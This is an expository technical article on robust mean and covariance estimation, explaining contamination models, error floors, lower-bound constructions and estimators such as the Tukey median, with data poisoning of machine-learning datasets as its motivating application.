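# Error floors in robust mean and covariance estimation, and what they mean for data poisoning

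## Estimating a mean when some of the data is hostile

Robust statistics is the study of how to keep estimates near the truth when part of the data is wrong. The field goes back to the work of John Tukey and Peter Huber in the 1960s. For most of its history, the bad data came from broken instruments, typing errors or overlooked subpopulations. In machine learning, it can also come from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants points in a dataset to spoil or steer the model trained on it. Because the attacker can pick the worst possible points, researchers assume nothing about the bad data except how much of it there is, and study how far off an estimate can be.

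Most of this theory starts with estimating a mean. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) describes mean estimation as a building block of more complex procedures, including linear regression and gradient descent. Gradient descent is the method that trains most models, and it works by repeatedly averaging a correction over many examples.

A dataset contains n points, each a list of d numbers. Most are inliers, drawn independently from a clean distribution P with unknown mean μ. An adversary chooses the rest, called poison points, which make up a share ε of the data, the contamination fraction. The estimator receives all n points in scrambled order, without labels, and returns an estimate μ̂ of μ. Its error is the Euclidean norm ‖μ̂ − μ‖, the straight-line distance between the estimate and the true mean. The fraction ε must be below one half, because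 an adversary with half the data could imitate the clean points around a different mean, and nobody could tell which half was real.

We also need an assumption about P, usually about its spread and tails. The covariance matrix Σ describes the spread in every direction, so the variance of the data along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv. Unless stated otherwise, Σ is the identity matrix I, so the standard deviation is one in every direction and errors are measured in standard deviations. If Σ is some other known matrix, a linear rescaling of the data reduces the problem to this case. P may be exactly Gaussian, written N(μ, I), or belong to the wider class of sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails in every direction are no heavier than a Gaussian's. The probability of landing more than t standard deviations from the mean along any v therefore falls at least about as fast as exp(−t²/2).

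### What the adversary may do

The standard contamination models differ in whether the adversary can remove clean points as well as add its own, and in whether it sees the sample before acting.

In additive contamination, which Huber introduced in 1964, the adversary chooses any distribution Q it likes, and every data point then comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)·P + ε·Q.

The adversary chooses Q in advance and cannot alter the clean points. In an adaptive version, the adversary first inspects the clean sample, then adds points of its choice until they make up a fraction ε of the whole. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, allow ε/(1 − ε) poison points per clean point, so at ε = 1% the adversary can add about 10,100 points to a clean sample of a million.

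Replacement contamination lets the adversary remove clean points and put its own in their place. In the oblivious version, the adversary must act before seeing the sample, and the total variation distance (TV) limits how far it can change the distribution. The TV between P and P′ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event. It is also the smallest probability with which a draw from P and a draw from P′ can differ when the two draws may be correlated freely, so changing P into P′ amounts to altering a fraction TV(P, P′) of the draws. The oblivious adversary may replace P with any P′ satisfying TV(P, P′) ≤ ε, and the data then comes from P′. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* that two Gaussians with identity covariance and means a small distance δ apart have a TV of about δ/sqrt(2π), or 0.4·δ, regardless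 of the number of dimensions.

The adaptive replacement adversary is the most powerful of the four. It sees all n clean points and then replaces any εn of them with points of its choice.

Being able to delete points as well as add them makes an adversary stronger. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension with ε = 1%, a replacement adversary can remove every point above 2.33, where the top 1% of the distribution begins, and leave that region empty. An additive adversary can only dilute it, because the mixture keeps at least 99% of the original density everywhere. The set of distributions within TV ε of P is therefore strictly larger than the set that Huber's adversary can produce, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) notes. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) observes that an adaptive replacement adversary can simulate an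 adaptive one that only adds points, by discarding εn clean points at random and inserting its own, and can likewise simulate one that only deletes.

An adaptive adversary, which sees the sample before corrupting it, can do more damage to a badly designed algorithm than an oblivious one, which doesn't. Blanc, Lange and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that takes flips of a fair coin and answers "yes" when the number of heads is divisible by 100. In a large sample, an oblivious adversary can barely change how often the answer is yes, while an adaptive one can count the heads and turn over a few coins to get whatever answer it wants. But *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that any algorithm that withstands an oblivious adversary will also withstand the matching adaptive one if it takes a polynomially larger dataset and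 runs on a random subsample of it.

The extra data is sometimes unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant cite the problem of testing the mean of a Gaussian under additive contamination, where n samples can be enough against the oblivious adversary but roughly n^(4/3) are needed against the adaptive one. Their theorem also requires a finite set of possible data points, or continuous data rounded to one, and they report a later construction on an infinite domain where the equivalence fails entirely. For the mean of a Gaussian, the unavoidable error still has the same order in all four models.

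Which model fits a poisoner depends on what the poisoner can access. Someone who can only contribute data, for example by posting web pages that a crawler will collect or by submitting product reviews, cannot delete other people's contributions, so the additive model fits. If the rest of the data is public, the adaptive additive model fits. Blanc and colleagues remark that the security and machine-learning literature commonly calls this model data poisoning. Replacing data requires more access, such as write access to the stored dataset. A guarantee proved against replacement therefore also covers someone who can only contribute, though perhaps pessimistically. However, an attack that works by deleting clean points does not show that a contributor could do the same damage.

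Terms for adversaries vary in meaning across this literature. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, and Kamath use "strong contamination" for adaptive replacement, which learning theorists call "nasty noise". But in the 2017 paper on learning a Gaussian, Diakonikolas and colleagues use the same term for an adversary that sees the clean points and then only adds to them. That paper's main result, an efficient algorithm with error of order ε, is for this weaker adversary, so a reader who takes "strong contamination" in its usual sense will overestimate what it proves. The meaning of "oblivious" also varies. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) allows an oblivious adversary to correlate its poison points with one another, so long as they do not depend on the clean draws, whereas Huber's model makes the poison points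 independent.

### Sampling error and the error floor

Even without an adversary, an estimate from a finite sample has some error, called sampling error. Each coordinate of the sample mean has variance 1/n, so the expected squared error over all d coordinates is d/n, and the sample mean is typically about sqrt(d/n) from μ. No estimator improves on this by more than a constant factor, but the error goes to zero as n grows.

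Diakonikolas and Kane stress that under the models above no estimator is consistent, meaning that contamination leaves every estimator with an error that does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. The error floor is the error of the best possible estimator with unlimited data, in the worst case over every clean distribution in the assumed class and every strategy open to the adversary. It depends on ε, the class of clean distributions and the contamination model, but not on the algorithm used. A particular algorithm may do much worse than the floor.

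Guarantees for robust estimators usually bound the error by the sum of sampling error and what Kamath calls the "cost of contamination". For Gaussian data, the best achievable sum is of order sqrt(d/n) + ε. Ignoring constant factors, if d = 10,000 and ε = 1%, the sampling term is 0.1 with a million points, ten times the contamination term. With a hundred million points, it falls to 0.01, equal to the contamination term. Beyond that, more data reduces the error very little, and only a smaller ε would help.

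### Why the obvious remedies fail

The sample mean fails here because a single hostile point can move it any distance. Moving one of n points by a distance R moves the mean by R/n, so in a dataset of a million points, moving one point by a billion shifts the mean by a thousand. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can make it arbitrarily wrong. For the sample mean, it is 1/n.

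An adversary this crude is easy to catch. The natural fix is to discard points that lie implausibly far from the rest and average what is left. This works fairly well in low dimension but fails in high dimension, because ordinary Gaussian points are themselves far from the mean. The squared distance of a clean point from μ is a sum of d squared standard normal variables, with mean d and standard deviation sqrt(2d), so the distance is very nearly sqrt(d). With d = 10,000, almost all clean points lie between 98 and 102 from the mean. A distance check has to accept points in that range to avoid deleting the clean data.

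The adversary can then put its entire share at the single point μ + sqrt(d)·u, where u is some direction of length one. Every poison point is at a perfectly typical distance and the check removes none of them. The mean of what remains is

(1 − ε)·μ + ε·(μ + sqrt(d)·u) = μ + ε·sqrt(d)·u,

an error of ε·sqrt(d). In the running example that is a full standard deviation, a hundred times ε. A looser threshold makes matters worse. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) describes the simple rule of dropping points whose norm exceeds 2·sqrt(d), and against that rule the adversary can move its points out to twice the distance and double the damage. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, make the general point that the sample mean can be off by order ε·sqrt(d) even after the removal of everything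 that is obviously an outlier.

Such poison is hard to detect even though it sits a hundred standard deviations out along u, because every clean point is also about a hundred standard deviations out along the line that joins it to μ. The poisoned points differ in that they share one direction. The statistician does not know u beforehand, and filtering algorithms work by finding it. If the adversary had scattered the same points in random directions at the same distance, their effects on the mean would have largely cancelled, leaving a shift of about sqrt(εd/n), which vanishes as n grows. A robust estimator does not need to remove poison of that kind.

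Another option is to replace the mean with the median. In one dimension, the median of contaminated Gaussian data has error of order ε, and no estimator achieves a better order. But the median has several generalizations to d dimensions, and the ones that are easy to compute bring back the factor of sqrt(d).

The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each of the d coordinates. Suppose the adversary places its points at μ + (1, 1, …, 1), which is the attack above with u pointing equally along all the axes. Each poison point is then at distance sqrt(d) from μ, but only one standard deviation above the mean in any coordinate, which is not unusual. In each coordinate, the poison puts a share ε of the data above the median, which moves the median from the 1/2 quantile of the clean distribution to the 1/(2(1 − ε)) quantile. For small ε, that is a shift of about 1.25·ε. This error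 is small in each coordinate, but over all d coordinates its Euclidean norm is about 1.25·ε·sqrt(d).

The geometric median is the point that minimizes the sum of distances to all data points. The same poison shifts it by about ε·sqrt(d), although it is the more promising candidate because it treats all directions alike and a convex program finds it quickly. At the minimum, the unit vectors from the geometric median to the data points must sum to zero. Each poison point contributes a full unit vector along u. Clean points, seen from μ, lie almost at right angles to u, so if the estimate drifts a distance t along u, a clean point contributes on average only about t/sqrt(d) in the opposite direction. These contributions cancel when (1 − ε)·t/sqrt(d) is about equal to ε, which again puts t near ε·sqrt(d). This calculation is heuristic, but Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation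 of Mean and Covariance*, prove a lower bound of this order. They use a Gaussian with zero variance along one axis and unit variance along the others, and a distribution within TV ε of it whose geometric median is off by order ε·sqrt(d) even with unlimited data.

Both of these medians have a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible, even though their error can grow with the dimension. A high breakdown point is the classical mark of a robust estimator, but it guarantees only that the adversary cannot move the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth, which is much weaker than keeping the error within order ε.

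The Tukey median, a point that is central in all directions at once, does keep the error to order ε whatever the dimension. But computing it is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm whose running time stays manageable as d grows. According to Kamath, every method known before 2016 had either a running time exponential in the dimension or an error that grew as a power of it.

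## Why no estimator can beat the floor

Even with unlimited data, the median has an error of order ε in one dimension, as does the Tukey median in many dimensions. No estimator can avoid an error of this order, because an adversary can make two clean distributions with different means produce exactly the same contaminated data. Nobody who sees only that data can tell which mean is correct.

### The two-distribution argument

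Let P and Q be two clean distributions in the assumed class, with means μ_P and μ_Q. Suppose the adversary has a poison distribution N_P to use when the clean data comes from P, and another, N_Q, to use when it comes from Q, such that

(1 − ε)·P + ε·N_P = (1 − ε)·Q + ε·N_Q.

The estimator then receives draws from the same mixture whether P or Q is the truth, so its output has the same distribution in both cases. By the triangle inequality, every possible output is at least ½‖μ_P − μ_Q‖ away from at least one of the two means. The probability of an error this large when P is the truth and the probability when Q is the truth therefore sum to at least 1, so at least one of them is at least ½. This holds for any number of data points and any amount of computing power.

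This argument depends on four assumptions. First, the estimator has only the data, so a few additional points known to be clean could allow it to distinguish P from Q. Second, P and Q are both possible clean distributions, which is why a narrower class of clean distributions can have a lower floor. Third, the adversary can choose any poison distribution. Fourth, P and Q are close enough for N_P and N_Q to exist.

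We can work out exactly how close. Write p and q for the densities. An additive adversary cannot remove clean points, so the contaminated density is at least (1 − ε)·p everywhere if P is the truth, and at least (1 − ε)·q if Q is. A mixture that fits both accounts must be at least (1 − ε)·max(p, q). The area under max(p, q) is 1 + TV(P, Q), because it consists of the area under p plus whatever part of q sticks out above p. A density has total area 1, so the mixture can exist only if (1 − ε)(1 + TV(P, Q)) ≤ 1, which rearranges to

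TV(P, Q) ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

When the two sides are equal, the contaminated density is (1 − ε)·max(p, q). The poison for P is the part of q that lies above p, and the poison for Q is the part of p that lies above q, each rescaled to have area 1. If P and Q are closer than this, the adversary has poison points left over and can add the same ones to both mixtures. If they are further apart, no poison can make the mixtures identical, and a statistician with enough data can tell P from Q.

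### A worked example

Take ε = 0.1 and let P be the standard Gaussian N(0, 1). Two Gaussians with unit variance and means δ apart have a TV of 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) = 1/9 gives

δ/2 = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))) = Φ⁻¹(0.556) ≈ 0.140.

The adversary can therefore make N(0, 1) and N(0.279, 1) produce identical data, so every estimator is off by at least 0.140 in one of the two cases. For small ε, the formula is close to sqrt(π/2)·ε, or about 1.25·ε.

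The median attains this bound. Its error is largest when all the poison lies on one side, which moves it to the 1/(2(1 − ε)) quantile, also 0.140, so the floor is exactly 0.140. Huber found in 1964 that the median has the smallest possible worst-case bias for a contaminated Gaussian.

The poison that achieves this, called the least favourable contamination, looks quite ordinary. The contaminated density is 0.9 times that of N(0, 1) to the left of 0.140 and 0.9 times that of N(0.279, 1) to the right. It forms a slightly widened bell with a dip of about 1% in the middle. If the true mean is 0, all the poison lies above 0.140. Its density rises from zero there, peaks a little above one standard deviation, and then falls. The contaminated distribution is symmetric about 0.140, so its mean is 0.140. The clean points have mean 0, so the poison, a tenth of the data, must average 1.40. Less than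 2% of the poison lies more than three standard deviations from the true mean.

The least favourable poison contains no obvious outliers to delete. A cruder adversary could shift the median by the same 0.140 by putting all its points at 1,000, but a statistician would easily spot and remove them. Under the least favourable poison, the sample mean and the median both err by 0.140. The median is still the better estimator because no other poison can make its error larger.

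Detecting the attack does not help either. The contaminated data has a variance of about 1.12, so a statistician who knows that the clean variance is 1 can tell that something is wrong. But the variance, like every other statistic, is the same whether the clean data is centered at 0 with poison above it or at 0.279 with poison below it.

### Replacement roughly doubles the floor

An adversary that can also delete points can confuse distributions that are further apart. This replacement adversary can change the distribution by a TV of up to ε. The even mixture ½P + ½Q has a TV of ½·TV(P, Q) from both P and Q, so the adversary can turn either one into this mixture whenever TV(P, Q) ≤ 2ε. By the triangle inequality, it can't make P and Q look the same if TV(P, Q) > 2ε. Setting 2Φ(δ/2) − 1 = 2ε gives a floor of Φ⁻¹(½ + ε), which is 0.253 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.5·ε when ε is small. The median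 again attains this floor.

This attack changes the variance less than the additive attack does, but it does more damage. At ε = 0.1 the mixture is two equal Gaussians about half a standard deviation apart, and its variance is 1.06.

In a real sample, the adversary can change only a fixed number of points, but the number it wants to change is random. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, handle this by pairing each clean point with a draw from the even mixture so that the two are equal as often as possible. They differ with probability ½·TV(P, Q), and the adversary replaces the clean point only when they do. With n points, the number of replacements fluctuates by order sqrt(n), so the adversary picks P and Q slightly closer together than the limit. In the rare samples that would still need too many replacements, it leaves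 the data unchanged. These adjustments weaken the attack very little when n is large.

| Contamination fraction ε | Floor, additive | Floor, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.126 |
| 10% | 0.140 | 0.253 |
| 25% | 0.431 | 0.674 |
| 40% | 0.967 | 1.28 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 2.33 |

These are the exact floors for the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian, in standard deviations. They are small when ε is small. For example, an adversary who contributes 1% of the data can force an error of about 1/80 of a standard deviation along a given direction, but no more than that if the statistician uses the median.

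### What happens when the poison is not free

The floor depends heavily on how freely the adversary can choose the distribution of the bad points. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (Kotekal and Gao, 2024) studies a problem in which that choice is restricted. A scientist runs thousands of hypothesis tests at once, and most of the test scores come from a common Gaussian background whose mean is unknown. The remaining scores are shifted by arbitrary amounts but have the same Gaussian noise as the background, so an adversary could choose the size of each shift but could not change the noise.

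The least favourable poison is impossible under this restriction because its density drops to exactly zero at the midpoint between the two means, and Gaussian noise would blur that edge. Kotekal and Gao show that the mean can then be estimated consistently, provided the clean points outnumber the bad ones by much more than sqrt(n). Their estimator uses the Fourier transform of the data, where the Gaussian noise has a recognisable form that the median doesn't use.

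However, the error falls very slowly as the number of points n grows. For a constant fraction ε, it is of order ε/sqrt(log(1 + ε²(1 − 2ε)²·n)). At ε = 0.1, going from a million points to a trillion reduces this by a factor of only 1.6. Although the floor is gone in principle, a statistician with a realistic amount of data gains little over the ordinary floor.

### The modulus of continuity

The same two-distribution argument applies to any parameter and any class of clean distributions. The modulus of continuity, ω(τ), is the largest gap between the parameters of two members of the class whose TV distance is at most τ. For the mean of a Gaussian with unit variance, ω(τ) = 2Φ⁻¹((1 + τ)/2). The floor is at least ω(ε/(1 − ε))/2 under additive contamination and at least ω(2ε)/2 under replacement.

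The floor is also at most the full modulus. Given unlimited data, a statistician knows the contaminated distribution exactly and can pick any member of the class that the adversary could have turned into it. The true clean distribution is also such a member, so the two are confusable and their parameters differ by at most the modulus. This procedure may be computationally infeasible, but it locates the floor to within a factor of two for every class. Finding the floor to within this factor therefore means finding the two confusable members whose parameters are farthest apart.

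The idea comes from David Donoho and Richard Liu. *Generalized van Trees inequality* (2024) recounts that their 1987 and 1991 papers used a modulus based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ, to explain how fast estimation error can shrink on clean data. Two distributions are hard to tell apart from n clean samples when their Hellinger distance is about 1/sqrt(n), so the largest gap between the parameter values of two such distributions shrinks toward zero as n grows. Under contamination, distributions within a TV distance of order ε remain indistinguishable however large n is, so the gap does not shrink to zero. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) credits a 1988 paper by Donoho and Liu for the modulus's use in robust statistics, and works with a modified version, the midpoint modulus, to get slightly sharper constants.

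Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, prove a general lower bound of this kind: for any family of clean distributions under Huber's model, the best achievable error is at least of the order of the clean-data error or the modulus, whichever is larger. In most of the problems they treat, the modulus is of order ε. An exception is sparse principal component analysis, the search for a few directions of unusually high variance that involve only a few coordinates. Its floor is of order ε/λ, where λ measures how far the variance along those directions exceeds the variance in other directions. If the difference is slight, a small fraction of poisoned data can rotate the estimate a long way. The modulus also exceeds order ε for some wider classes of clean distributions, though only by a logarithmic factor for the sub-Gaussian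 class.

### Many dimensions

The lower bound carries over to d dimensions unchanged, because the total variation distance between two Gaussians with identity covariance depends only on the distance between their means. The adversary picks a line through the true mean and runs the one-dimensional attack along it. It is less obvious that the error need not grow with d, since it does for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians.

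The Tukey median does this by choosing the point with the greatest depth. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data on either side of a hyperplane through it, taken over all such hyperplanes. A point on the edge of the data has depth near zero, because some hyperplane through it has almost all the data on one side.

Suppose the data is unlimited and the contamination additive. Any half-space whose boundary passes through the true mean μ contains half of the clean distribution, so it holds at least (1 − ε)/2 of the data. The depth of μ is therefore at least (1 − ε)/2, and the deepest point is at least as deep. Now let that deepest point lie at distance t from μ, and consider the half-space that starts there and faces away from μ. It contains a share 1 − Φ(t) of the clean distribution and at most all of the poison. Its total must still reach the required depth:

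(1 − ε)(1 − Φ(t)) + ε ≥ (1 − ε)/2,

which gives t ≤ Φ⁻¹(½ + ε/(1 − ε)). The dimension has dropped out. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.282, and for small ε it is about 2.5·ε, twice the floor for additive contamination. The bound becomes infinite when ε/(1 − ε) reaches one half, at ε = 1/3. As Chen and colleagues note, 1/3 is also the highest breakdown point that the Tukey median can have, so it pays for its accuracy by giving way sooner than the coordinate-wise median, which survives up to one half.

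Another method takes the median along each of many directions and looks for a point consistent with all the medians. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version that uses a net of 2^O(d) directions and combines the medians with a large linear program. It also achieves an error of order ε, but takes time exponential in d.

This approach accounts for the factor of sqrt(2) between the best upper and lower constants in Diakonikolas and colleagues. They measure error as the total variation distance between the true and estimated Gaussians. The additive floor is at least ε/2 in this distance, and their estimator reaches ε/sqrt(2), apart from lower-order terms. These are about 1.25ε and 1.77ε in standard deviations.

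The gap comes from geometry. In every direction, a one-dimensional estimate confines μ to a slab of width ε. The slabs intersect in a convex region in which no two points are more than ε apart, and the estimator returns the centre of a ball that covers this region. On a line, a region of diameter D fits inside a ball of radius D/2, but in more dimensions it may need a larger ball. The corners of an equilateral triangle with side D are 0.577·D from its centre, and for higher-dimensional versions of the triangle this distance approaches D/sqrt(2), or 0.707·D. Any convex region of diameter D fits in a ball of radius D/sqrt(2), so the loss never exceeds a factor of sqrt(2).

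An adversary may not be able to exploit this. To do so with triangles, it would have to make three means, each at the full confusable distance from the others, all fit the same data. It cannot do that by adding points, because covering two densities at that distance already uses up the whole area of the mixture, and the third density rises above both of them somewhere. The factor may therefore come from the method of proof.

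### With a finite sample

Sampling error adds to the floor. With n points in d dimensions, the observed share in every half-space at once is typically within order sqrt(d/n) of its true probability, because half-spaces are simple shapes. The depth argument still works if we allow for this error, and it gives the Tukey median an error of order sqrt(d/n) + ε. Chen and colleagues prove this for ε below 1/5, remark that the proof works for any ε safely below 1/3, and give a lower bound of the same order.

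As long as ε is below sqrt(d/n), which means fewer than about sqrt(nd) poison points, sampling error dominates and poison does not change the order of the total error. With a million points in 10,000 dimensions, that threshold is 100,000 poison points. The coordinate-wise median has an error of order sqrt(d/n) + ε·sqrt(d), so its error starts to rise at only about sqrt(n) poison points, here 1,000.

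These rates assume that the data varies equally in every direction, which real data seldom does. Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Statistically optimal robust mean and covariance estimation for anisotropic Gaussians*, remove the assumption. They replace d by the effective rank r(Σ), the sum of the variances along all the axes divided by the largest variance in any direction, ‖Σ‖. Against a replacement adversary, their estimator has an error of at most

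c·sqrt(‖Σ‖)·( sqrt(r(Σ)/n) + sqrt(log(1/α)/n) + ε )

except with probability α, where c is a constant. No estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The effective rank can be far smaller than d. If the variances along 10,000 axes are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, it is about 1.6. With a million points, the sampling term is then about 0.0013, compared with 0.1 for data that varies equally in all directions. The contamination term does not shrink in the same way, because the adversary can attack along the direction of largest variance. More data therefore stops helping much sooner when a few directions dominate. At ε = 1%, and ignoring constants, contamination overtakes sampling error at about 16,000 points in this example, compared with a hundred million when the variances are equal.

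Their estimator is also built from directional medians, but it averages each one over small random changes of direction. The averaging avoids the usual step of controlling all directions through a net, which would reintroduce a dependence on the dimension. Like the Tukey median, the estimator takes exponential time to compute.

All these bounds concern the distance from the estimate to the true mean. Someone investigating a poisoning might care more about how far the estimate moved from where it would have been on the clean data. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows that any estimator with the optimal error of sqrt(d/n) on clean data can be moved by at least order ε + sqrt(εd/n) from its clean-data output. With a million points in 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1%, the extra term, sqrt(εd/n), is about 0.003, three times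 ε. This term appears even if someone replaces a random share ε of the points with fresh draws from the same distribution.

### When nearly half the data is bad

As ε approaches one half, the floor goes to infinity, but slowly. In the table, it is only 2.33 standard deviations under replacement when 49% of the data is bad. The growth is slow because Gaussian tails are so thin. The overlap between two Gaussians shrinks extremely quickly as their means move apart, so even when the allowed TV between P and Q is close to 1, their means can be only a few standard deviations apart.

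Most earlier work held ε below some fixed value under one half, which hid this behaviour inside the constants. Peng and Neykov give the rate for every ε < ½ under adaptive replacement. With k bad points out of n and a standard deviation of σ in every direction, the best achievable mean squared error is of the order of the larger of

σ²·d/(n − 2k) and σ²·ε²·log(e/(1 − 2ε)).

The second expression is the contamination term. For small ε, the logarithm is close to 1 and the term is approximately ε². For every ε in the table, the exact one-dimensional floor under replacement is between about 2 and 2.5 times the square root of this term, so the formula tracks the floor well.

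The sampling term has n − 2k rather than n − k because an adversary can make each bad point cancel a good one. The adversary in the proof leaves n − 2k points unchanged and uses them to work out how plausible other means are. It then draws a rival mean at random, weighted by plausibility. It pairs up the remaining 2k points and replaces one member of each pair, chosen at random, with a draw centred on the rival mean. Each pair now has one point from the true distribution and one from the rival's, in random order, so the pairs support both means equally. Only the n − 2k unchanged points carry any information about which mean is right. If 490,000 of a million points are bad, the statistician is effectively working with 20,000.

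Peng and Neykov also allow for prior knowledge of where the mean can lie. If the statistician knows that at most s of the d coordinates of the mean are nonzero, the d in the sampling term falls to about s·log(ed/s). The contamination term doesn't change, because the adversary needs only two means that the statistician can't tell apart, and many such pairs are sparse. Prior knowledge lowers the contamination term only when it confines the mean to a region smaller than the floor.

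### When some sources are cleaner than others

A single ε gives every data point the same probability of being corrupt. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) gives each point its own known probability, as when a dataset combines curated and scraped material. Its estimator discards every point whose corruption probability exceeds a threshold t and runs an ordinary robust estimator on the rest. If m(t) points remain, the squared error is of order d/m(t) + t², and the estimator uses the t that minimizes this sum.

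Suppose there are 10,000 curated points with a corruption rate of 0.1% and a million scraped points with a rate of 5%, all in one dimension. Using all the points gives an error of order 0.05, nearly all of it from corruption in the scraped data. Using only the curated points gives an error of about 0.01, so it is better to discard the scraped ones. For one-dimensional Gaussians, Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that no estimator improves on thresholding, which discards points above a chosen corruption rate, by more than a constant factor. In d dimensions, their upper and lower bounds on the squared error differ by a factor of sqrt(d), so a better weighting of the points with higher corruption rates might still reduce the error.

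## How the floor depends on what is assumed of the clean data

The error floor is a property of the class of distributions assumed for the clean data, not of a particular dataset. Two statisticians with the same poisoned data face different floors if one assumes the clean data is exactly Gaussian and the other assumes only that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. The second must allow for more clean distributions, so the adversary has more pairs of distributions that poisoning can make indistinguishable.

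When the assumed class of clean distributions is wider, the pairs of distributions it adds tend to differ only in their tails. A small amount of probability far from the centre barely changes the total variation distance between two distributions, but it can change the mean a great deal.

Robust mean estimation is impossible without some assumption about the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of distributions on the line that put probability ε on their mean and zero probability on every other single point. In clean data, any value that appears twice must be the mean. An adversary that can replace points can remove every copy of that value, and the data then carries no information about the mean.

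### Hiding a difference in the tails

At ε = 1%, the error floor for the mean is 0.0127 if the clean data is exactly Gaussian, but at least 0.027 if the clean data may be a Gaussian with one tail cut off. If we remove the top 1% of N(0, 1), which is everything above 2.33, and rescale the rest to have area 1, the resulting distribution has a mean of −0.027. When the clean data comes from this distribution, an additive adversary can supply the missing tail as poison, so that the contaminated data is exactly N(0, 1). The adversary can do the same with the mirror image, which lacks the left tail and has a mean of 0.027. By the two-distribution argument, every estimator errs by at least 0.027 in one of the two cases.

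Diakonikolas and colleagues use this construction to prove that the floor for sub-Gaussian data is at least of order ε·sqrt(log 1/ε). The top ε fraction of a Gaussian lies at a distance of order sqrt(log 1/ε) from the mean, so adding or removing it moves the mean by ε times that distance.

The same calculation works for other classes. A probability mass ε at distance t from the centre contributes ε·t to the mean, so the shift is limited by how large t can be before the distribution leaves the class. Suppose the k-th moment, the average of |x − μ|ᵏ along any direction, is at most 1. A mass ε at distance t contributes about ε·tᵏ to that average, so t can be at most about ε^(−1/k), and the mean moves by at most about ε^(1−1/k).

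| Class of clean distributions | Probability beyond distance t | How far out a mass ε can lie | Order of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | about exp(−t²/2) | sqrt(log 1/ε) | ε·sqrt(log 1/ε) |
| Sub-exponential | about exp(−t) | log(1/ε) | ε·log(1/ε) |
| Bounded k-th moment | at most 1/tᵏ | ε^(−1/k) | ε^(1−1/k) |
| Bounded covariance (k = 2) | at most 1/t² | 1/sqrt(ε) | sqrt(ε) |

*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) covers all four rows with one formula. It defines each class by a convex increasing function ψ and a scale σ, and requires ψ(|x − μ|/σ) to average at most 1 along every direction. The floor is of order σ·ε·ψ⁻¹(1/(2ε)) for every ε below 0.499. Setting ψ(x) = x² gives the bounded-covariance row, and ψ(x) = exp(x) − 1 gives the sub-exponential one. With ψ(x) = x, which bounds only the average distance from the mean, the formula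 gives a constant, so the floor does not approach zero as ε shrinks.

The error floor can be much higher for heavy-tailed clean data than for a truncated Gaussian. Suppose 98% of the data lies at 0, 1% at 10 and 1% at −10, and one of the two outlying groups is poison. The clean data has a variance of 1 in either case, but its mean is 0.101 if the poison is at −10 and −0.101 if the poison is at 10. The observed data is the same in both cases, so every estimator errs by at least 0.101 in one of them, which is eight times the Gaussian floor.

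Peng, Prasadan and Neykov (2026), in *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise*, use a variant for an adversary that can replace points. Either all the clean points sit at one location, or each has probability ε/2 of landing at a distant location instead. The adversary moves any distant points back to the common location, so in a large sample the statistician almost always sees only identical points in both cases. At ε = 1%, the distant location is 14 standard deviations away, and the two possible means differ by 0.071 standard deviations.

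### Why Gaussian data has a lower floor

For exactly Gaussian data, the information-theoretic floor is still of order ε, not ε·sqrt(log 1/ε). The truncated distributions are sub-Gaussian but not Gaussian, so a statistician who knows that the clean data is Gaussian can rule them out. Two Gaussians with the same gap between their means, 0.054, have a TV distance of about 0.021, while an additive adversary with 1% of the data can hide a TV distance of at most 0.0101. About 93% of the difference between the two Gaussians lies within 2.33 standard deviations of the centre, where clean points are plentiful and the adversary would need more than 1% of the data to hide it.

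Diakonikolas and colleagues remark that their guarantee of order ε for Gaussian data also holds for symmetric sub-Gaussian distributions that are smooth enough near the mean. More precisely, the median must be a robust estimate of the mean along every line. Symmetry makes the clean median equal to the mean, and poison then shifts the median by about ε/(2f), where f is the density at the centre (about 0.4 for a Gaussian).

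If the clean data are not symmetrically distributed, the median can be a wrong estimate of the mean even with no poisoned data. An exponential distribution with mean 1 has a median of 0.69, and collecting more data does not remove this error.

Symmetry lowers the floor even when tails are heavy. Peng and colleagues prove that contamination adds a term of order ε·σ² to the best achievable squared error when the noise has finite variance σ², but only ε²·σ² when the noise is also symmetric. The floor on the unsquared error therefore falls from σ·sqrt(ε) to σ·ε, the Gaussian rate. Peng and colleagues credit Novikov, Steurer and Tiegel with observing this in 2023 for special families of symmetric distributions.

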